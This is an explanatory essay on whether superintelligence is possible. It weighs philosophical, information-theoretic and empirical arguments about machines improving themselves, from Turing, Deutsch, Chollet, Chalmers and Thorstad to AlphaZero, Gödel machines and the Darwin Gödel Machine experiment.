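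They also argue that a system which divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks would have none for any of them. But people care about a finite number of tasks, and learning one often helps with another, as algebra does with physics. They recommend replacing the term AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that could learn to outperform humans at anything important humans can do, and could also do things humans can't. Such a system would nearly meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

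François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of machine reasoning, also holds that human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense", and has used this idea to argue against runaway self-improvement. He measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. If one player masters a game in ten rounds and another in ten million, Chollet counts the first as more intelligent even if they end up equally good. A machine could therefore outperform everyone and still be less intelligent than people by this measure. But the measure doesn't guarantee that people rank highest, since a machine might learn the game in five rounds.

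### Deutsch: people can already understand everything

David Deutsch has no doubt that AGI is possible. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School, he derives its possibility from the universality of computation, the idea behind the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. He uses the same universality to argue that no machine could be above people in kind. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), and he explained it further in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. In outline:

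1. The brain is a universal computer, so only its speed and memory limit which programs it can run.
2. People can increase both, with pencil and paper, with computers, and perhaps one day with additions to the brain.
3. If people still could not understand something that another being could, part of the world would be inexplicable, and believing in such a thing is like believing in the supernatural.
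4. So people can understand anything that any being can, and a machine could at most be faster or have more memory.

Deutsch was responding to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that some aspects of reality may be beyond people just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch thinks the difference between people and apes is mainly one of programming. He guesses that someone who could rewire an ape's brain neuron by neuron could make it run a human mind. In his view, people became "universal explainers" in a single jump, and there is no higher level to reach.

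Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, objected that more than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where people cannot do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence. If everyone is a universal explainer, these people should be able to understand quantum computing. Deutsch replied that, except for those with brain damage, they could if they had the right background and wanted to enough. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it. Patel also mentioned that the IQs of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that inherited differences matter. Deutsch answered that an unmeasured cause, such as how adults respond to a child's appearance, might explain the correlation.

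These replies make the claim very hard to test, because Deutsch can blame almost any failure to understand on a person's ideas or motives. The third step is also doubtful. One kind of being could understand something that another can't without that thing being supernatural, as people understand quantum theory and chimpanzees don't. Deutsch would say that people are universal explainers and chimpanzees are not, but Rees's question was whether people are universal explainers.

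The universality of the brain doesn't settle that question, because carrying out a computation isn't the same as understanding it. A commenter in the online discussion says that in kindergarten he could have learned the rules for manipulating logical symbols without knowing what they were for. Similarly, a person with a computer might carry out every step of a machine's reasoning without understanding it, whether or not the person and computer together did.

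Deutsch has since put more emphasis on motives. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes a meeting on 24 September 2025 at which Sam Altman told Deutsch that language models might solve quantum gravity within a few years. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch holds that people show they are general intelligences by their stories, and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. By this standard, a model that found a theory of quantum gravity only because someone asked for it might not be a general intelligence, even though it would have outperformed every physicist who has worked on the problem.

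### Faster, more numerous or better

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer. If Deutsch's argument is sound, it rules out only quality superintelligence, and only if "cleverer" means able to understand things that people never could.

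The other two could be enormously powerful. A machine that thought like a good mathematician but a thousand times faster would do a thousand years' work in a year. A thousand copies would do a million years' work in the same time, although some problems could not be divided among them. Chalmers would not count the extra speed as extra intelligence, but Bostrom's definition depends on performance, and speed improves performance at most tasks with a deadline.

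Faster thinking helps less when the work involves waiting for physical processes. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve such problems "thinkism", and says that nobody could discover how cells age without a great many experiments. Suppose a drug takes four years of thinking and six years of trials to develop. A machine that thought a thousand times faster would reduce the four years to about a day and a half, but the trials would still take six years. The machine might save some of that time by choosing better experiments, a difference in quality that Deutsch's argument allows.

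A large enough difference in speed can also put an explanation out of reach. If a machine produced a proof ten billion words long, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need 76 years to read it. Deutsch replies that people could use the machine's own technology to think as fast as it does. If that became possible, those people and the machine would both be far beyond anyone alive today.

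## Can a program write a program more capable than itself?

Good's intelligence explosion requires machines that design better machines. Some critics say this cannot happen even once, because a program can only rearrange what its programmers put into it.

### Lovelace's objection

The objection goes back to Lovelace's remark of 1843 that Babbage's Analytical Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything".

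Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she was describing the machine she knew, not claiming that no machine could ever think for itself. Turing then considered stronger versions of her remark. To the claim that machines never do anything really new, he replied that the same may be true of people, since nobody can be sure that their original work did not grow from what their teachers taught them. He rejected the claim that machines never surprise anyone, because they often surprised him.

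He thought the objection assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. The rules of arithmetic determine whether 1,000,009 is prime, but someone who knows the rules still has to calculate to find that it equals 293 × 3,413.

Turing also proposed a machine that learned. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, quotes Turing's estimate that sixty programmers might need fifty years to write an adult mind line by line. Turing suggested writing a child's mind instead and educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages. If so, much of what the adult machine knew would come from its education and not its programmers.

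Lovelace's objection rests on an older maxim, that an effect cannot exceed its cause. Descartes used a version of it in 1641 to argue that God exists. In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, published on The Technium, Kelly explains the maxim's appeal by pointing out that puppets don't breathe and statues don't reproduce. But he also gives counterexamples. Children outdo their parents, and programmers who were not chess masters wrote a program that beat the world champion.

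One can defend the maxim by attributing the extra ability to an intelligence behind the universe, but that intelligence might also give a superintelligence its ability, as with Dembski's regress.

### How much information a program can add

A modern version of the objection uses K from Legg and Hutter's formula. The algorithmic information of a string of symbols x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. A million digits of π contain very little algorithmic information because a short program can calculate them, while a million random digits almost certainly contain a great deal because no program much shorter than the list can print it.

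If a program p takes an input y and prints x, then:

K(x) ≤ K(p) + K(y) + c

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. The inequality holds because anyone who has short descriptions of p and y can combine them into a program that prints x. So if a program takes no input, prints another program x and then halts, x cannot contain much more algorithmic information than the program that printed it.

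A program that keeps running can produce many outputs, so the stopping time also matters. Computers store programs as binary numbers, so a few lines of code that count upwards in binary will eventually write down every possible program, including a superintelligence if one is possible. But someone would have to tell the counter when to stop, and the number at which to stop is as long as the program they want.

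This also limits a program that repeatedly rewrites itself without any input. Its nth version depends only on the first version and on n, and specifying n takes at most about 2 log<sub>2</sub> n bits. After a million rewrites, the program could have gained at most about 40 bits plus a constant, and 40 bits is enough to store a five-letter word. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) describes an open-ended intelligence that exceeds this limit, but it has to assume that the system keeps adding things that no fixed program could compute from the system's history.

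Holloway relies on such limits in Mind Matters (2020). He says that the halting problem and Kolmogorov complexity (another name for algorithmic information) prevent a program from reaching fundamental insights by optimization, even if its goal is novelty itself. The inequality is a theorem about the length of descriptions, so Holloway still has to show that an insight needs a long description.

### Combinations of what is already there

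In *On the Computability of Artificial General Intelligence*, Mappouras and Rossides (2025) define AGI as the ability to innovate in a field and unlock functional capabilities previously unknown in that field. They claim to prove that no algorithm can demonstrate a functional capability that was not already present in the initial algorithm. They conclude that no AI can be truly creative in any field, although it can combine and permute the capabilities it has.

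The exception for combinations is broad, because engineers can build any digital circuit out of one component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. A champion chess program and a program that designs medicines are both combinations of NAND gates. If combinations never count as new, the theorem is compatible with a machine that cures every disease. If some count as new, Mappouras and Rossides need to show that no algorithm can find those.

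The word "present" raises a similar difficulty. If a capability counts as present in a program whenever the program will eventually develop it, the conclusion is true by definition, and it also applies to people if brains are computable. To exempt people, Mappouras and Rossides would need Bringsjord's premise that minds have powers no Turing machine has.

Mind Matters (2026) makes a more modest version of the argument by distinguishing "output novelty" from "algorithmic novelty". It argues that an existing algorithm can produce surprising and valuable results, but the credit belongs to whoever invented the algorithm, and today's AI systems do not invent new computational principles. This distinction is hard to apply to programs that write programs, because their outputs are algorithms. For example, AlphaEvolve's method of multiplying matrices in 48 steps is both an output and a new algorithm.

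Some evidence suggests that such systems mostly recombine known ideas. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (2026), a report on AI agents that design algorithms, found that the agents' best results were sophisticated adaptations of known techniques. When a reviewer exposed a flaw, the agents often patched it instead of trying a more original approach. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) argues that language models can prove theorems from established premises but cannot form original premises from experience. Both claims are about current systems, and later systems could overcome these limits.

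*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) argues that an AI could verify a certain theorem about its own limits if shown the proof, but could never have come up with the theorem itself. It adds that retraining would not help, because each retrained version would have its own such theorem. But a program that can check a proof can also find it, by generating every string of symbols in order of length and checking each one until it reaches the proof. This would take far too long in practice, but the paper's claim is about what is possible in principle.

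### Learning from one's own output

A program also cannot extract more information about the world from its data than the data contain. The mutual information I(M; D) measures how much the data D reduce uncertainty about some fact M. If a program computes Y from D and has no other source of information about M, then I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D) by the data-processing inequality. For example, if a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that a 3 and an 8 look identical, no software can recover the digit from the photograph alone.

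Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a language model that learns from text it has written itself. Let Q be the probabilities that the model gives to each possible text, and R the probabilities given by a successor trained to imitate it. The successor's average error, or loss, is:

H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

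H(Q), the unpredictability of the model's own text, is fixed. D(Q‖R) measures how much R differs from Q and is zero only when they are identical. The best possible successor is therefore an exact copy. If a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time, a perfect imitator will too.

In practice the successor learns from a limited sample, which makes things worse. Zenil and colleagues use a simple model in which each generation copies the frequencies in N samples from the last. They measure diversity by the chance that two randomly chosen outputs differ. On average, diversity falls by a fraction 1/N each generation. With 100 samples per generation, about 37% of the diversity is left after 100 generations.

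A little outside data can prevent this decay. Suppose the samples are unlimited, and each generation mixes the model's output with data from a fixed outside source. If the outside share starts at 1/2 and then falls to 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the model still gets arbitrarily close to the source, with only 1% of the original discrepancy left after 99 generations. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half the original discrepancy never disappears.

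These results assume that a model's only task is to reproduce its own output. A successor can outperform the original model if it trains only on the original's answers that a proof checker has accepted. Zenil and colleagues give the same account of programs that play against themselves or that rewrite code and time the result, since success is measured by the rules of the game or the running time, independently of the model.

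They therefore say their thesis is narrower than a universal impossibility theorem. A self-improving system needs what they call symbolic model synthesis: building explicit structures, such as programs or equations, and testing them. They accept that a neural network could do this, and that frontier systems such as Fable and Astra already include some of it. They think the hardest case is a system that has to improve its own tests, because it may wrongly count agreement with itself as success.

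Tests in the outside world also add information in the ordinary sense. A yes-or-no experiment can supply up to one bit, so ten well-chosen experiments can identify the best of 1,024 designs. People depend on outside information too. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes (3 billion letters at two bits each), and anything else a person knows has to come from outside it.

### Short programs and great skill

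The bound on algorithmic information would rule out self-improvement only if greater ability always required more information, and it doesn't. In noughts and crosses, a program can try every possible continuation to the end of the game, mark each final position as a win, a loss or a draw, and work backwards to find the best move. Chess is also finite if the rules end games that go on too long without progress, so the same method would play it perfectly, and the program would fit on a few pages.

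No computer could finish the calculation, because chess has about 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions. But a perfect player contains very little algorithmic information, possibly less than a bad chess program that stores a long list of poor moves. A gigabyte of random coin tosses, which can't play chess, contains far more than either program.

Hall's more general example is Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall sees no barrier to ever better approximations. He thinks this rules out any theorem that machines cannot improve beyond a fixed level.

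Zenil and colleagues tested whether language models are approximations of this kind. They gave 26 models sequences of digits generated by small programs and compared their predictions with those of a simple counting method. A mixture of methods that gives the counting method a tenth of its weight can never fall more than 3.32 bits behind that method. After 24 digits, the best model was 4.5 bits behind and the median model was 36.5 bits behind. The models are therefore poor approximations to the ideal, but this does not show that a program cannot write a better one.

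AlphaZero is the clearest case in which computation turned a short description into skill. DeepMind introduced it in 2017. It had the rules of chess but no human games, and it began with a neural network that chose moves more or less at random. It then repeated a cycle:

1. For each position, the network estimated which moves were promising and who would win.
2. A search used these estimates to look ahead and choose a better move than the network alone would have chosen.
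3. The program played whole games against itself in this way.
4. Training adjusted the network to predict the moves that the search had preferred and the results of the games.

The improved network then made the next search better. After about nine hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero could beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

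The trained network still contains little algorithmic information, because anyone with the rules, the training program and its random starting numbers could reproduce the network by repeating the calculation. AlphaZero is therefore consistent with the theorem, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a program cannot produce one more capable than itself.

AlphaZero does not show that a program can improve without limit. DeepMind's researchers wrote its search and training methods, and it never changed them. Chess also has exact rules and a definite result, which most human work lacks.

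A critic might reply that a superintelligence, unlike a chess player, needs far more information than people could supply. But a theorem by Gregory Chaitin makes this hard to establish. For any consistent system of axioms, there is a number L such that nobody can use the axioms to prove that a particular string contains more than L bits of algorithmic information, meaning that no program of L bits or fewer prints it. Otherwise, for a large enough L, a program shorter than L bits could search for the first such proof and print the string it described, contradicting the proof.

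*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states that L is often no more than a few thousand bits, whereas frontier AI models encode terabytes. A model's size is only an upper bound on the algorithmic information it contains.

### What a limited learner can extract

Finzi and colleagues present AlphaZero as a puzzle for information theory. It learned almost nothing by the standard measures, because the rules of its games and its training method are both simple to describe. They argue that these measures leave out the amount of computation required, and propose one that includes it.

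They call the new measure epiplexity. Suppose someone wants to describe a set of data X as briefly as possible, using a program P that assigns probabilities to the data within a time limit T. The total length of the description is:

|P| + E[log<sub>2</sub>(1/P(X))]

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. Epiplexity is the length of the program that makes the total smallest. It measures the patterns that a learner with limited time can use. For that program, the second term measures what looks random to the learner.

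A thousand coin tosses have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program is enough to model heads and tails as equally likely, and the other thousand bits are noise. Endless repetition has little epiplexity and little noise. English text has much more epiplexity, because a long program that captures spelling, grammar and facts makes the text much easier to predict.

Unlike algorithmic information, epiplexity can increase through computation alone. An observer with unlimited time could simply run the rules of the Game of Life, but one with less time does better to learn about the objects that emerge on the grid, such as the "gliders" that travel across it. Those objects appear only when someone runs the rules. Similarly, AlphaZero's games against itself contained patterns that its network could learn, even though every game followed from the rules and the training program.

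Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not guarantee that what a model learns will help with any particular task. They prove that epiplexity can grow without bound, but the growth in their example is only logarithmic, and the proof relies on an unproven assumption about cryptography. For real data, they estimate epiplexity from how quickly a neural network's errors fall during training. Their work answers the claim that computation cannot create anything worth learning, but it does not show how much a machine could gain from its own data.

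### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. Ordinary machine tools make things simpler than themselves, while living things have produced more complicated descendants. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his conclusion that machines below a critical size could build only simpler ones, while machines above it could build others at least as complicated as themselves, in a process that could become "explosive".

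Von Neumann's design for a self-reproducing machine has a constructor, which builds whatever a tape describes, a copier, which copies the tape, and a controller. The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the copied tape into the new machine. If the tape describes all three parts, the machine reproduces itself.

Someone can now add a description of another device, such as a calculator, to the tape. The parent has no calculator, but its offspring will have one and pass it on. A random error in the description could also be inherited, as a mutation is. The parent's complexity therefore does not limit what it can build, as long as the tape contains the right description.

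This refutes the idea that a machine can only make simpler machines, but it does not show where a better description would come from. Von Neumann did not exactly define complication or the threshold. He described complication as "the potentiality to do things", not as how involved the object itself was. On this view, a short program that plays perfect chess is highly complicated, although it contains little algorithmic information.

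Zhang and colleagues suggest measuring the threshold by the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. By that measure, it would be very low in some settings, since Ray's first program in Tierra copied itself with 80 instructions. But they also point out that copying a file depends on an operating system outside the file, so the result depends on how much outside help one counts. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) remarks that self-reproduction is easy to recognize and hard to define, and tries to define it with algorithmic information.

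Reproduction is also a poor test of the ability to design something better. Turing suggested in 1950 that most minds are like a nuclear reactor too small to sustain a chain reaction, because each new idea leads to less than one further idea on average. He asked whether a machine could be made in which each idea leads to more than one. Kelly thinks that a frog could never design a mind better than its own, and that people might not be intelligent enough to do so either.

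Hall has the better answer to this worry. Any one person forgets, tires and dies, but the scientific community has kept improving its theories and methods for centuries. If engineers could build one machine as capable as a person, they could build a community of them. That would show that machines could do what science has done, but not that they could go on improving without limit.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different threshold for language models. They suggest that a system can sustain its own improvement only if it can simulate its own workings and test changes to them. They think today's models can do this only partly. Logic does not rule out the full ability, because Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain and use its own text. But the threshold rests on an analogy with von Neumann's machines, and AlphaZero improved greatly without any model of how it worked.

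### A program that proves its changes will help

In *Gödel Machines* (2003), Schmidhuber designed a program that could rewrite all of its own code. A Gödel machine starts with some method of solving problems and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the initial software, what is known about the surroundings, and a utility function, which scores how well the machine does over its lifetime.

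The searcher searches for a rewrite together with a proof that making it now will give a higher expected score than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine makes the change. The rewrite can replace any part of the code, including the searcher.

Suppose the machine often has to put 1,000 names in alphabetical order, and its current routine compares every name with every other, which takes about a million steps. A better routine needs about 10,000. If the axioms specify how long each step takes and how many lists remain, the machine may be able to prove that the new routine will save more time than switching takes. If it finds that proof, it will switch and sort a hundred times as fast, without any new information about the world.

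Schmidhuber also proves that the change is the best available, relative to the axioms and the utility function. If the machine leaves its code alone, it keeps searching for a better rewrite, so a proof that changing now is better must account for everything it might have found by waiting.

The Gödel machine's guarantee covers only changes that the machine can prove useful. By Gödel's theorem, some true statements have no proof from its axioms, so it may miss some real improvements. It also misses any whose proof would take too much time or memory. Schmidhuber answers that if no proof exists, people cannot do much either. But engineers constantly adopt improvements that they have tested but cannot prove. A new engine or medicine would rarely meet the Gödel machine's standard, because nobody has axioms that describe the world well enough.

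The Gödel machine shows that self-improvement involves no contradiction, but it does not show that proofs that a change is useful will be short enough to find. Zhang and colleagues report that practical systems no longer require such proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, rewrites its own code and judges the new versions by their results on programming tests, so only experiments can show how far it will improve.

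## Does repeated self-improvement keep yielding gains?

AlphaZero and the Gödel machine show that a program can produce a more capable one. Good's intelligence explosion also requires the improved program to produce a still better one in turn, and the gains to add up to something large.

### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this thesis, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer could design a machine at least 10% more intelligent than the best its designer could design.

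If each generation improves on the last by 10%, 50 generations multiply the starting level by 1.1<sup>50</sup>, or about 117. But if each gain is half the one before (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on), the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow, and nearly all of it comes in the first five.

The gains might also shrink more slowly. In the middle row of this table, the nth generation brings a gain of 10% divided by n.

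| Gain in each generation | Level after 10 generations | After 50 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 10%, 10%, 10%, … | 2.59 | 117 | No limit |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … | 1.33 | 1.56 | No limit, but doubling takes about 620 generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25%, … | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never above 1.22 |

Improvement in the middle row has no ceiling, so a hundredfold improvement is possible in principle. It would take about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup> generations, or nearly two trillion years at one generation per second. Showing that returns diminish therefore doesn't show that improvement has a limit, though when returns diminish this fast, the lack of a limit hardly matters in practice.

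Gains can also grow. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom relates the growth of a system's intelligence to the design effort that goes into it, which he calls optimization power, and to its resistance to improvement, or recalcitrance:

Rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Suppose the system does its own design work, so that optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, I grows by a fixed percentage each year. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of change is proportional to I<sup>2</sup>, and each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that takes three months, so in theory infinitely many fit into two years. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the system gains the same amount every year.

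Chalmers gives two reasons for his thesis. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to lead to breakthroughs that raise the next generation's intelligence by more than 10%. He also says that a fairly small advantage in design ability over the average person let Turing design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

The philosopher Thorstad (2024) rejects this argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. The example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fiftieth generation of machines. Thorstad also thinks Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing such systems.

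Both criticisms are fair. Chalmers himself says that diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he adds that the thesis need not hold for every system or forever. If each generation improved on the last by 10%, the thesis would have to hold for only 49 generations for there to be a hundredfold increase.

### Harder ideas and slow parts

Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that intelligence would grow explosively. One is that very fast growth rarely lasts, so anyone who predicts it needs unusually strong evidence. For example, the world's population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Demographers now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

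His next reason is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research led to more than 40 new US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, it led to less than one. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but the research needed to sustain that pace grew eighteenfold.

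The chip figures do not show that progress would slow down if machines did their own research. An eighteenfold rise in research effort over about 21.5 doublings of transistor counts means that each doubling raised the effort needed by roughly 14%. The industry met this need by hiring more people, because better chips did not make their designers much cleverer. If the machines were the designers, and each doubling raised their research output by more than 14%, progress would speed up even though ideas were getting harder to find. Thorstad can reply that doubling the number of transistors may add far less than 14% to a machine's research ability. Settling the question also requires evidence on how much each doubling would improve the machines as researchers.

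His third reason is bottlenecks. If a fraction b of a task cannot be sped up, and the rest becomes s times as fast, the whole task becomes 1 / (b + (1 − b)/s) times as fast. If b is a tenth, making the rest a thousand times as fast makes the whole task only 9.9 times as fast, and no further improvement to the rest can take it past 10. Fast thinking may not much shorten some work, such as building a chip factory or a power station.

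This is a strong objection to predictions of superintelligence within hours or days. It is weaker against predictions over decades, because engineers can work on the slow part once it delays everything else.

Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together produces heat that engineers struggle to remove. He is right that growth in any one technology must eventually stop. But the brain needs very little power, so physics must allow more efficient computing than present chips achieve.

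His last reason is that performance rises much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey showing that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

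However, whether a gain counts as linear depends on the scale. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as many game points. Someone who gains 400 rating points every decade improves linearly in Elo, but her expected ratio of game points against a fixed opponent rises about tenfold each decade. Chalmers noted that an argument for explosive growth can work on one scale and fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. People who predict an explosion therefore also have to say what they are measuring.

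### Brains and civilisations

Chollet argued against runaway self-improvement in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He said that no person has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own. He thought building one would take a whole civilisation, with its books, computers and institutions, a very long time, and that a single machine could not do it alone, just as a single person cannot.

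Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His best example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. In three days of playing against itself, it worked out the strategy of Go well enough to beat the best players, who had centuries of other people's games to study. No person could have done that alone. So a single system can sometimes outdo what a civilisation has learned, and Chollet needs to explain why designing AI is different.

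One plausible difference between Go and AI research is that a game of Go takes almost no time or money to play, whereas testing a new design for a large AI model can take months and a great deal of money. Yudkowsky sees no sharp distinction between Go and scientific research, but he does not show that research can be practised as quickly and cheaply.

Chollet's other main argument is that self-improving systems are already common and do not explode. Factories make better factory robots, conquered territory helps an empire conquer more, and science produces better instruments for science. Each time, he says, some other part of the system holds back the part that is improving, so progress is linear or levels off. By his reckoning, physics advanced no faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous 50 years, although far more people worked on it. In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François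 Chollet*, he adds that the rising number of scientific papers measures only the resources science consumes.

Yudkowsky replies that there can be no general rule against exponential growth, because the world economy has grown exponentially. That is correct, but an economy growing at 3% a year takes about 24 years to double, which is too slow to count as an explosion. He largely concedes that recent scientific progress has been linear and blames human institutions, but he offers no evidence that machines would avoid the problem.

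The two also disagree about how much thinking speed matters. Chollet wrote that human brains were never an important bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but cannot run new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress in AI might become 50 times as fast. By the formula for bottlenecks, he is assuming that only about 2% of the work would not speed up. If the true figure, which neither man had measured, were 20%, progress would be about five times as fast.

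Yudkowsky adds that several of Chollet's arguments would also have ruled out human intelligence. Chimpanzees depend on their bodies and surroundings too, and no chimpanzee is much cleverer than the rest, yet people walked on the Moon. This reply is effective against the claim that nothing can greatly exceed human intelligence, but it does not show that a machine would do so by improving itself quickly.

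### The compiler that improves itself once

In "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" (The New Yorker, March 2021), the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared self-improving AI with a compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run.

A compiler can make itself faster by translating its own code, but the improvement ends after one round unless somebody writes better code. Suppose a programmer writes a new compiler that produces faster programs, and translates its code with her old compiler. The new compiler produces fast programs but runs slowly itself, because the old one translated it. If she then uses the new compiler to translate its own code, she gets a version that also runs fast. If she repeats the step, she gets the same program.

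The comparison to a compiler fits a system that applies the same improvement repeatedly, but not one that changes its own source code, as the Gödel machine does, because each round then starts with different code. Changing code is harder than translating it, though, and Chiang doubts that a program with human-level intelligence would know what to change.

He argues that nobody expects a person with an IQ of 300 to work out how to raise someone's IQ from 300 to 350, so we have no reason to expect the equivalent from machines. *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, a blog post, replies that the steps can be much smaller. Going from 300 to 301 sounds more feasible, and 50 such steps would be enough. This works only if every step is as large as the last. If each were half the size of the one before, the IQ would never get past 302.

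Chiang also imagines a program that is as good as an average programmer and runs a hundred times faster than a person for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a century with one programming task, and he would not expect a breakthrough. The blog post objects that a program, unlike a person, can use as much extra computing power as someone supplies, and that researchers have improved AI this way without understanding how the resulting networks work. This is a good reason to think machines will get better, but it does not make the improvement recursive, because people still build the computers.

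### Slow growth and no growth

Most of these objections are to an intelligence explosion, not to superintelligence itself. Chollet writes that civilisation as a whole "will create superhuman AI", and according to The Decoder, his laboratory Ndea now aims to build AI that improves itself through experience. Chiang thinks that recursive self-improvement does occur, but "at the level of human civilization as a whole", as quoted in *Until Its Time Comes*, another reply to his article. Thorstad writes that his reasons for doubting an explosion do not make one physically impossible, and he is willing to assume that machines may approach human intelligence.

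Slow growth can also produce superintelligence eventually. Thorstad calculates that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. He rightly concludes that ordinary exponential growth is too slow for an intelligence explosion, but a superintelligent machine that arrived in 350 years would still disprove the claim that superintelligence is impossible.

These arguments support impossibility only if the gains from all sources together fall short of what superintelligence requires. Machines that could improve themselves by only 21% would still benefit from new hardware, new data and the work of human engineers. If they started slightly below the best human specialists, a 21% gain might be enough to overtake those specialists. Chalmers adds that even a limited rise in intelligence would have some of the effects of an intelligence explosion if the machines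 also became much faster.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

Researchers have begun to test self-improvement directly. The best-known experiment, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), started with a coding agent, which is a language model combined with ordinary code that supplies its instructions and tools. This agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files.

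The system kept an archive of agents and repeated the following cycle 80 times:

1. It chose an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. The agent examined records of its own test results and proposed a new feature for itself.
3. It edited its own code to add the feature, which produced a new agent.
4. The new agent tried a set of programming tasks. If it could still edit code, it joined the archive with its score.

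The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same while the agents rewrote the code around it. One added a way to view selected lines instead of a whole file, and others began making several attempts at a task and choosing the best.

The agents' share of solved tasks rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which uses several programming languages. Flaws since found in coding benchmarks make such scores less exact than they look. The researchers chose both tests, and the agents could not change the tests or the procedure for choosing parent agents.

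A comparison run bears on Chalmers's thesis. The original agent did all the editing in that run, so better coders never edited their successors. The run made early progress, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system continued to improve. Better coding ability therefore brought some increase in the ability to make a better coder, at least for 80 rounds.

The improvements also carried over to another benchmark and another language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the original agent. When the researchers replaced the language model with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of a SWE-bench sample and the evolved agent solved 59.5%.

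But the experiment cannot show where the gains end. A run took about two weeks, its best agent did not match the leading commercial ones, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have brought further gains. They also say that the unchanged language model limits what the system can do. Eric Zelikman and colleagues found signs of such a limit in 2023, with a program that used a language model to rewrite its own improvement procedure. Over several rounds, the procedure got better with GPT-4 and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5.

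*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes two later systems that vary the design. Live-SWE-Agent adds to its own tools while working on a problem. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by the success of its whole line of descendants. Its designers had found that an agent's own score poorly predicted how good its descendants would be. Doing a task well and producing good successors are therefore partly separate abilities, even when both consist of writing code.

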